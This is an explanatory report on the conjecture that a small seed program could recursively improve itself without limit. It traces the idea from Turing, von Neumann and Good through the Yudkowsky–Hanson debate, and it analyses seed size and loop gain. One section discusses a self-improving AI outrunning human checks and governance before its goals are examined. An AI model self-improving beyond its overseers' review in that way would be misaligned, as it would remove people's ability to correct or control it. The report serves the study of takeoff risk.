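# Recursive self-improvement from a small seed algorithm: could a simple adaptive program bootstrap itself without limit?

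## What the conjecture claims and what counts as a small seed

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes better at improving itself, so that each gain helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". A bolder conjecture is that even a short, simple program that adapts to feedback could, given enough computation, redesign itself repeatedly and keep gaining capability with no foreseeable end.

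If the conjecture is true, someone could build a program that fits on one printed page and improves itself without limit, though nobody has done so yet. The program would start with a rule for learning from experience, a test that separates better results from worse, and the ability to read and change its own code, including the learning rule. At first it might struggle to sort lists of numbers. After some weeks it might find a faster way to search for programs and add that to its own code. The faster search could then find a better learning rule, which the program could use to master mathematics and engineering and eventually to design learning systems that no human engineer can follow.

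Self-improvement "without a foreseeable stop" could still end eventually. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, accepts that physics limits what any computer can calculate, but adds that present machines are probably very far from those limits. It is unclear whether self-improvement would stall on its own long before reaching them.

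### The seed and its parts

The *seed* is everything the self-improving process starts with: the program, any trained model or code library it relies on, and whatever judges its changes. It does not include the computation the process uses later. Most people count less strictly than this. For example, if a 200-line script sends its questions to a language model containing a hundred billion learned numbers, the seed includes both the script and the numbers, and nearly all the competence is in the numbers. A large model like this, trained on broad data and used as a base for other systems, is called a *foundation model*, and the script around it is called the *scaffold*.

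The similar-sounding term *seed AI* comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and means an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A seed AI need not be small. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple", meaning that an early AI might think badly and still need many specialised parts.

Once the process is running, the *improver* makes changes to the *content*, which is the stock of knowledge, code or genes. The *evaluator* determines whether a change was for the better, and may be a proof, a test, the rules of a game, survival or a human judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning until some mechanism assigns a score.

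Human knowledge most easily slips into a supposedly simple seed through the evaluator. A thousand hand-written tests may contain more information than the program they test. When the evaluator is survival in a real environment, its information is harder to measure, because nobody can write out a complete description of a forest or an ocean. In that case, it makes more sense to ask what the process learned from the environment than how long the evaluator is.

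### Short, cheap to run and easy to find

People call a seed "small" for three different reasons, and confusing them has muddied a good deal of argument.

Strictly, *seed size* is the length of the seed's shortest description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, a program padded with a million blank lines is still small, while a table of a million unrelated answers is large, even though looking up an answer is simple. Yudkowsky (2006), in the mailing-list exchange *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, used a giant lookup table to show that a simple process can contain a great deal of knowledge, while a complex one can contain very little. An untrained learner might be small in the way the conjecture needs. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that treats the brain as a general learning system, describes an untrained seed made up of a starting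 set of assumptions about the world, a goal and a learning algorithm. The essay predicts that the assumptions will be tiny, in bits, compared with what the machine later learns.

A seed with very short code may still need a great deal of computation. A program that tries every possible program takes very few lines to write, but Yampolskiy notes that running it is infeasible. Estimates for human-level AI vary widely. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, guesses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and again in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that about one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough both to train such an AI from scratch and to run it. He reports that Yudkowsky has claimed ridiculously little computation would do, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected orders of magnitude more than Byrnes does. A commenter replying to Byrnes on the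 forum LessWrong put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $200,000 at the time. These are all guesses about a machine that does not exist, and they rely on contested estimates of what the brain computes.

Even a small seed could be hard to find. Byrnes compares the search for a simple principle of intelligence with the Riemann Hypothesis, which remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may look short and elegant once someone finds it. Yampolskiy observes that the minimum size of a self-improving program is unknown, and that brute force might find one if that size were very small. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. For a page of 3,000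 characters, the number of candidates has more than 7,000 digits. Blind search is therefore hopeless for all but the shortest programs, and any realistic route to a small seed needs a search guided by what it finds along the way, as human research and natural selection are.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In 2002, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of self-improvement by dividing a self-improving process into an improver and what he called a content base. In *weak self-improvement*, the content accumulates and helps further content accumulate, while the improver stays the same. His leading example is human culture, in which knowledge made it easier to acquire more knowledge, so it grew faster and faster on "essentially constant brainware". He also classed the evolution of human ancestors as weak, since natural selection changed their genes without itself getting better at improving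 them. In *strong self-improvement*, changes to the content also make the improver better at improving. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked this way and proposed seed AI as the first process that would.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real distinction here. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may be a fixed piece of code with little built-in knowledge, which compares bids from the levels below and picks the highest. Improving the lower levels could then make the whole system as intelligent as any change to the top would. He also thought culture had changed thinking itself, since people discovered the axiomatic method, pass it on in words, and reason better because of it. Yudkowsky replied that an agent may apply its entire intelligence to improving itself, whichever level contributes most. He argued that culture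 only makes use of a brain it did not build. People cannot think their neurons into firing at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, and good advice about testing theories does nothing for a rock it is carved into. He did concede some of the history, now calling culture's growth "accelerating" rather than exponential and saying he was no longer sure that the evolution of human ancestors had accelerated at all.

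Baum's examples still blur the line between content and improver somewhat. The axiomatic method is content when it lies in a book and part of the improver when a mathematician uses it. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games, is also hard to classify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "genetic" improvement, which changes an AI's design, from "memetic" improvement, which works through the data an AI produces, and from the gains that come when many AIs divide up the work. It classes AlphaZero, whose design is fixed, as memetic. Yet AlphaZero's trained network guides the search that generates the next round of training games, so part of the improver did get better while the learning rule stayed the same. A better way to settle such cases than labelling them is to run the changed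 improver on new material and see whether it outperforms the original.

Yampolskiy's classification, from 2015, has three levels:

- *Modification* changes code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself from detection software.
- *Improvement*, which he also calls weak self-improvement, tunes a system within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm that adjusts a program's parameters toward a set goal is typical; it collects the easy gains early and then slows down.
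- *Recursive improvement*, his strong kind, replaces the method itself with a different one, more than once, and each version is better than the last at producing its successor.

A system does not reach the top level just by adding hardware. Buying more memory of the kind it already has does not make it better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" slightly differently from Yudkowsky. He associates the weak level with quickly diminishing returns, whereas human culture counts as weak in Yudkowsky's 2002 sense even though it accelerated for millennia. Yampolskiy also describes a true recursive improver as one whose gains would grow with time, which makes the hoped-for result part of the definition. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote that strong self-improvement need not be exponential, early or late, and that its first effects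 would probably be small. Below, "recursive self-improvement" means strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's 2002 sense, and whether the gains then grow remains a question of fact.

Most recent writers also ask whether the improver itself changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt Yampolskiy's levels and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires the system to revise its improver, not merely keep changes for later use. The criterion in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) is a change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. Chen and colleagues focus instead on the evaluator. They call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement" and count a system as open-ended only if it also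 changes its own standard. By that definition, a program could rewrite its whole learning rule and still be bounded if its standard were fixed from outside. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall into the bounded category, though they warn that work inside the leading AI companies is visible only to the extent that the companies publish it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "recursive improvement" in a looser sense, in which the loop may run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure rather than consist of one AI rewriting itself. This usage is reasonable, but it doesn't support the small-seed conjecture. If a company's model helps to train its successor, the seed is very large, since it includes the model, the company's code and, arguably, the knowledge of its staff.

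### Four premises

The conjecture comes apart into four premises. The arrangement is this report's own.

1. *A short program suffices.* Given enough computation and experience, a seed of small length can grow into a generally competent system.
2. *People or a search can find it.* The program exists in a place that human research, or some automated search, can reach.
3. *What it learns reaches its own learning machinery.* The system's growing competence improves the improver as well as the content.
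4. *Each round pays for the next.* An improvement makes possible a further one at least as large.

A person can accept any of these premises without accepting the others. Byrnes accepts the first two, in the form of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that someone has yet to discover, but thinks the third hardly matters, because such an AI would become vastly superhuman within a couple of years even if it never worked on its own code. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought strong self-improvement was achievable, but wrote, "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core." He thought programmers would first have to build a core that was already somewhat intelligent. An AI company that uses its models to speed up its own research may supply evidence about premises 3 and 4, but it supplies hardly any about premise 1, because its starting point is so large.

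Premise 4 is about the size of a return. By *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had come to regard this as the key issue, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Its importance is easiest to see when the return is expressed as a number, the *loop gain*, which is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces.

Suppose the gain is 0.5. A first improvement of 1 leads to a second of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the total never exceeds 2. For any constant gain *g* from 0 up to but not including 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *g*) times the first improvement, so a gain of 0.9 gives a limit of ten times the first improvement. At a gain of exactly 1, every improvement is as large as the first and the total grows without limit. At 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last, and the fiftieth after the first is about 117 times as large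 as the first. A loop with a gain of 1 or more is a *runaway*, meaning that its improvements do not die out by themselves.

Yampolskiy gives an example of a loop that dies out, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster does the same to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. These figures are illustrative and correspond to a loop gain of 0.15. The program does work on itself, but self-reference alone produces very little improvement.

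Real gains would not stay constant, either. Suppose the gain starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out. The improvements from successive rounds are then 1, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7, 3.3, 3.6, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to zero, for a total of about 27. Someone who saw only the first five rounds would see them growing and might well conclude that the growth was a runaway. The gain also doesn't account for time. If a round brings twice the improvement of the last but takes ten times as long, improvement per year has slowed.

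### Why the size of the seed matters for catastrophic risk

If an obscure AI could improve to far beyond human ability, it might do so before anyone had checked what it was trying to achieve. How likely people are to see this coming depends on all three measures of the seed. A short method is hard to keep secret, because a single email can leak it and the leak can't be undone. The computation the method needs determines who can afford to run it and whether rules that apply only to very large computers would cover them. How hard the method is to find determines how many groups find it, and how soon.

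Byrnes considers the most worrying combination, a method that needs little hardware and little further research. If training takes about one gaming card, tens of thousands of people around the world could use the method once it is known. He expects between 0 and 30 person-years of research to separate the first impressive results from *superintelligence*, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks two years would be a long time for it, and that a single training run might be enough. Knowing the location of every giant data centre, and the code running in each, would help governments only marginally.

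Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect today's language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. His post gives no argument for the figure of one graphics card, and some replies on LessWrong criticized similar weak points. One reader was surprised that he thought the brain's algorithm so simple that someone must discover it soon and nearly all at once. Another complained that only intuition supported the claim that a small, little-noticed group would suddenly reach the frontier. A reader who discussed the hardware estimate agreed with Byrnes that AI governance has more or less failed already if the estimate is right, so the dispute is over whether it is.

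A short seed that needed a whole country's power supply to run would be easy to copy but hard to use, and limits on large computers would cover it. If every workable seed had to contain a foundation model, few organisations could build one and outsiders could easily see their data centres, at least until someone stole a finished model. Evidence about small seeds therefore helps show which precautions are worth taking.

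That evidence comes from biology, mathematics, computer experiments and the AI industry, and the same four questions apply to every case. What was in the seed, including the evaluator and anything trained or written beforehand? Where did new information come from once the process was running? If a program learned from a library of text, its gains did not come from the seed alone. Did the improver itself improve, or only what it produced? When did the gains stop, and why? A process that stopped improving when it ran out of computation is much weaker evidence against the conjecture than one that stopped with computation to spare.

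## Early statements, from Turing to the first "seed AI"

Most early writers who imagined machines improving machines did not expect the process to start from anything simple. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came closest to proposing a small seed, but he expected people to do most of the redesigning.

### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted a computer to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought a good player would need no more than about 10⁹ bits of storage, at least against a blind opponent, which was half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The hard part was writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand bits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, provided that none of their work was thrown away.

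To save time, Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He did not estimate the length of the child program and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one simple machine a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also considered building in a complete system of logical inference from the start, and left open whether that or a simpler program was better.

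Even the simplest child machine would get most of its knowledge from its teachers. Turing assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also saw that reward and punishment carry very little information. A pupil taught only this way can learn no more from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments allows, and would need thousands of yes-or-no questions to work out the text of a poem. He therefore wanted the teacher to also give instructions in a symbolic language, which the machine would have to be able to follow. A human also judges the changes to the machine, so if the seed includes the judge, Turing's seed is far larger than the child program.

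Turing proposed that an experimenter build one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. He compared this with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often trace its cause and think of a change to fix it. A person makes the improvements in this scheme, and that person does not become more capable just because the machine does.

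In one passage Turing went further and suggested that a reasoning machine could learn rules for choosing its next step. Many steps are permissible at every point, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. One such rule might be to drop a method once the machine has proved another to be quicker. The machine might work out some of these rules for itself, and better reasoning could then help it find still better rules. Its learning would therefore change part of its own learning machinery, but only part. Turing held that the underlying rules of operation never change, and he described the ones that do change as claiming "only an ephemeral validity".

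Turing also compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were "supercritical" and could turn a single idea into a whole theory. He considered animals' minds very definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

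Turing's analogy between a mind and an atomic pile applies loop gain to ideas, with the threshold at a gain of 1. But a supercritical mathematician could keep producing theorems without getting any better at producing them. Turing did not connect the pile with the child machine, and the analogy gives little support for starting small, since a pile becomes critical by getting bigger. He also did not offer it as evidence, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

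### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann had already described a different kind of threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures appeared posthumously in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). His editor, Arthur Burks, worked from a poor transcript of a lost recording, so the exact wording is partly a reconstruction.

Von Neumann began with the puzzle of how complicated things can arise from simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other, plus rules for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. By "complication" he meant how involved an object's operations are, rather than how intricate it looks, though he admitted he could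 not define the idea properly.

He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that above it, if the arrangement is right, the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was "in the millions" of elementary parts.

To show that complexity need not decline from one generation to the next, von Neumann designed a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, muscles that contract, and tools that join or cut. A long chain of girders serves as a tape, with a side piece standing for 1 and the absence of one for 0, and can hold a coded description of any machine. The design works as follows:

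1. A constructor, *A*, reads the description of any machine *X* and builds *X* from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
2. A copier, *B*, turns one description into two identical ones, without acting on what they describe.
3. A controller, *C*, has *B* duplicate the description of *X* and then has *A* build *X* from one of the copies. It ties the other copy to *X* and releases the pair.
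4. Someone now supplies the combined machine *A* + *B* + *C* with a description of *A* + *B* + *C*. It builds a second *A* + *B* + *C* with the same description attached, which can reproduce in its turn.

*A* follows the tape as a set of instructions, while *B* copies it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Copying a straight chain is also much easier than listing the parts of a machine that connect in every direction.

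If the tape describes *A* + *B* + *C* plus an extra device *D*, a parent without *D* will build offspring that have it. A machine can therefore build something with more parts than it has itself. But the design for *D* was already on the tape, so none of the information is new.

New designs arise only through random mutation. A mutation in the description of the reproductive machinery (*A*, *B* or *C*) usually makes the offspring sterile, whereas offspring can pass on a change to the description of *D*. The machinery therefore stays the same while *D* varies. This is weak self-improvement at best, and even that would need an environment that favours better versions of *D*. Von Neumann did not include such selection. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he promised to show that machines could build any other machine and reproduce themselves. He was more cautious about whether they could evolve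 into more efficient kinds, because the question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". Explosive synthesis remained a conjecture, though researchers were still building formal work on his ideas in 2026.

Von Neumann's "millions" also counts a machine's parts, so it does not give the size of a seed. A machine with millions of parts can have a short description if most of it repeats, as a brick wall does. He thought that exact definitions of his dozen kinds of part would fit on two printed pages, and said he had no good estimate of how many parts a machine would need. His threshold concerns construction, so a machine well above it might be unable to solve a single problem.

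### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good wrote about an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), six years before his best-known paper. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An explosion would "clearly" follow, he wrote, and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was near some critical size. In that case, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

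Some of I. J. Good's ideas from 1959 would suit a small seed. He guessed that an efficient intelligent machine would combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose local wiring was at least partly random. Random wiring spares the designer a lot of work, since a large enough random network will contain any smaller network the machine may need. He added that "pseudo-random" wiring, generated by a fixed rule, would let every machine start out identical. Although Good did not say so, a network of billions of connections generated by a short rule has a short description, so nearly everything useful in it would have to come from training.

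Good also described what amounts to strong self-improvement. He said that a system learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method of modification a "type II" procedure, which the system could also improve, "and so on". For the evaluator, he suggested that a machine could reward itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences, and so improve without any outside response. This would require a measure of how simple a description is, and he acknowledged that there was no adequate one. He did not work out how large the gains would be at each level, or whether they would continue.

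The argument reached its famous form in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

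The third step is less secure than it looks. People design advanced machines in teams, using knowledge that thousands of others have left them. A machine could be better than any one designer and still fall short of the whole team, though this matters less if the machine is far better than any one designer or if people can run many copies of it. The fourth step needs a series of better machines, while the third provides only one, and the gains in a series may shrink to nothing. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was assuming that each round of improvement would be enough to produce the next.

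The argument starts from a machine that is above human level by definition, so even if every step holds, it gives no reason to think that a simple program could become one. Someone could accept the argument and still believe that the first ultraintelligent machine will need an enormous hand-built program. Good wrote that the designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) put the starting point somewhat lower, defining an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI, but this still leaves open how to reach human level.

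In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, expected a general theory of problem solving to come first, most likely within 2 to 25 years. He thought a machine that could usefully work on improving itself might follow five or ten years later. He did not say how short or long a program based on the theory would be. He noted that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's EURISKO had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

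Solomonoff's explosion also starts from machines at about human level. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both begin at 1. If *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers, then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

Money buys machine researchers, and the price of computing falls faster as their number grows. He set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years. The equations combine to give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, where *c* is the size of the community and *R* is its initial growth rate. Because growth rises with the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if yearly spending would at first buy a tenth of the original community's capacity,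 and cutting that spending to a tenth only roughly doubles the wait.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that growth would be at least a hundredfold. He said the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which would require technologies that nobody had yet discovered. The feedback in his equations works through the price of hardware, and the programs never improve. Even if he was right, we could learn little from the result about how far a small program can improve itself.

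### Yudkowsky's case against a simple core

In a mailing-list message of 26 November 1999, Yudkowsky defended his claim to have invented the term "seed AI". A correspondent, Rob Harris, had seen it on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and thought it was a flashy name for artificial life, the simulation of living things in software. Yudkowsky replied that he had published the term before then and that others might have reinvented it with a different meaning. Harris also asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand" its own code.

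Most of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, from 2002, deals with that difficulty. In it, Yudkowsky described the general intelligence he thought a system must have before it can usefully rewrite itself, and argued that this intelligence has no simple core. He thought a mind consists of many interdependent subsystems, and that leaving out an essential one could be as fatal to an AI as removing the heart is to a person. A designer who starts with one elegant mechanism may therefore have nothing that works well enough to improve.

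Blind trial and error also has trouble improving things whose parts depend on each other. Yudkowsky's example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution could in principle reassign one of the spare words to a new amino acid, allowing a wider range of proteins. But that word already occurs throughout the genome, and changing its meaning without replacing it everywhere at once would wreck the organism. A human designer can plan such a coordinated change, while evolution needs a path on which every step is beneficial by itself.

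"Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI," Yudkowsky wrote. Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer beneath complicated events, but AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeroes, and have to work out how to arrange them. Knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one. He blamed the search for a single essence of intelligence for many of the field's failures. He thought the search persisted because search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms each work on their own, without a store of existing machinery, so researchers keep reusing them. He thought such methods could be useful tools but were no substitute for a complete mind.

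The heart example shows that a finished organism needs all its main parts, but whatever produces the organism may not need them, since a fertilised egg has no heart. A simple learner might likewise grow the subsystems it needs. Yudkowsky himself cited 750 megabytes as the amount of DNA that specifies a human being, which is 6 billion bits, or about six times what Turing allowed for the imitation game. That is far more than a page of code but much less than a large foundation model, although DNA works inside a living cell and the person then learns from the world for years. Foundation models are neural networks, one of the methods Yudkowsky considered insufficient. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a simple program would make quick progress than to think that none could ever work.

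Yudkowsky also argued that an AI can help to design itself only as far as it is already intelligent. At the beginning it would understand only small pieces of its own code, and the programmers would have to supply clear measures of success for each. He described the progress he expected as a series of "epochs". At first the AI is like an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. It has a fixed set of tricks and is finished once it has used them all.

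In the next epoch the AI searches for improvements. Extra computing power sometimes lets it find more, but the computation required grows exponentially. If each new improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last, a millionfold increase in computing power yields only about six more. Later the AI understands programming well enough that it nearly always sees many possible changes, most of them minor. At this stage only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of change, but in the last epoch on his list, its own changes sometimes do this too.

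Yudkowsky separately described how the work passes from people to the AI. The AI starts out no more useful to a programmer than an ordinary compiler. It then improves a few components, and later takes over a significant part of the work, though people still supply nearly all the creativity. Eventually it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. He ended the list there, remarking that the field generally treated anything further as taboo, but went on to say that the AI would match and then surpass the programmers.

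Open-ended self-improvement might come after that. By the time the AI had used up every improvement it could see, it would have become intelligent enough to see the next set. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the size of one fall matters less than whether the others stand close enough to topple. He said nobody knew where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast progress would be afterwards.

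On this account, a program without significant intelligence never gets past the level of the compiler. Yudkowsky therefore would not rely on an unintelligent core to bootstrap itself, and called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

Even so, he did not rule out a simple start. Evolution had produced general intelligence without having any itself, so in theory a core that cannot deliberate might do the same. This disturbed him because he could see how such a system might work but could not think of a way to bring it within a human moral frame of reference.

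## The dispute over how much has to be built in

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI might improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event known as "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Much of the argument was about economics and speed, but it depended on how much people have to build into a seed AI before it can get the rest for itself.

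### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, with a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to spend millions on improving them in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another, but he thought such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

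The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

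Applied to AI, his argument comes to this:

1. A capable mind needs a large stock of content, meaning knowledge, skills and ways of doing things.
2. Content builds up in small pieces, which many different parties contribute.
3. As a technology matures, designs converge on common standards, and competitors copy or buy one another's pieces.
4. A small project that works alone therefore cannot pull far ahead of everyone else.

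Hanson's confidence in the importance of content came partly from Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO. Lenat had concluded from that program that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand in a logical notation. Hanson admired Cyc and thought people should keep adding knowledge until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Such a seed needs a minimum amount of knowledge, all of which people have to supply.

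Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would keep some simple mathematics at best, because its other entries had meaning only to the people who read them. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format.

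Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would share much with each other. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so neither could simply hand its ideas to the other. Improvements to source code would be just as hard to pass between AIs of different designs. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. A better mouse saves an engineer time but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with tools.

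### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

Yudkowsky's own argument started from the difference between people and other animals:

1. People outcompete species that had millions of years longer to accumulate content, and they do it because their brains have a better architecture.
2. Good architecture comes mostly from deep insights, and few of them are missing. He suggested about ten, of which perhaps only one or two were very important.
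3. With the right algorithms, thinking needs little hardware. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.
4. Improvements do not pass easily from one AI to another.
5. A small project that found the missing insights could therefore race ahead alone.

Hanson thought the human advantage was a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate culture. He said that if someone improved the brains of a few people and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more accumulated knowledge. He also thought that many insights are small and very few are large, much like the sizes of cities, and that most "new" architectures rearrange old ones. In his view, AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

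The forest example is less decisive than it sounds, because nobody proposes to keep the AI away from books. An AI that could read well would absorb most of humanity's written content within weeks. But Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the AI would need a clever design or a mass of prior knowledge to reach that level of reading.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that "lumpy design", the extent to which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than on many small ones, can help one competitor beat the others by a wide margin. It was on Hanson's list of such factors, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, adding recursivity and some factors of his own. If AI design is lumpy, a small group can win by getting one choice right, so knowing how lumpy it is would help to settle the dispute.

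Yudkowsky's claim about a handful of insights may be consistent with his 2002 description of a mind as many interdependent subsystems with no simple core, just as rockets are complicated machines even though the basic ideas behind steering them are few. During the debate he still wrote that human-level work in a field like biology would need "a whole mind and architecture standing behind it". Years later he remarked that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had argued for against Hanson. By his own account, he still expected a complex architecture in 2008. If he had changed his mind since 2002, it was about how many ideas people would need to find such an architecture.

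### What a seed needs around it

Doubts about a self-improving seed long predated the debate. In *Self-Improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) reported that the belief that an AI could learn and improve itself indefinitely had become known as "the bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build such an AI had consistently failed for half a century. This record is hard to interpret, because a hopeless program and a good program on a computer that is far too slow will both fail.

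In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a seed AI as a more sophisticated version of Turing's child machine. The child machine fills a more or less fixed architecture with content, while a seed AI can also improve the architecture. A seed AI would at first depend on trial and error and on help from its programmers, and would later understand itself well enough to design new algorithms. Bostrom defines the seed by what it can eventually do and sets no limit on its size, so both Hanson's hand-filled database and a one-page program could qualify.

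François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejected the idea of a seed that grows by itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A person raised outside human culture would achieve very little, so most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. A better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits they impose.

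Chollet's argument is a serious objection to a program that is cut off from the world and can study only its own source code. It is a much weaker objection to a small seed, since a newborn child starts with none of its culture's content and learns it from other people. The argument implies that the information has to come from somewhere, but the system could receive it after the start.

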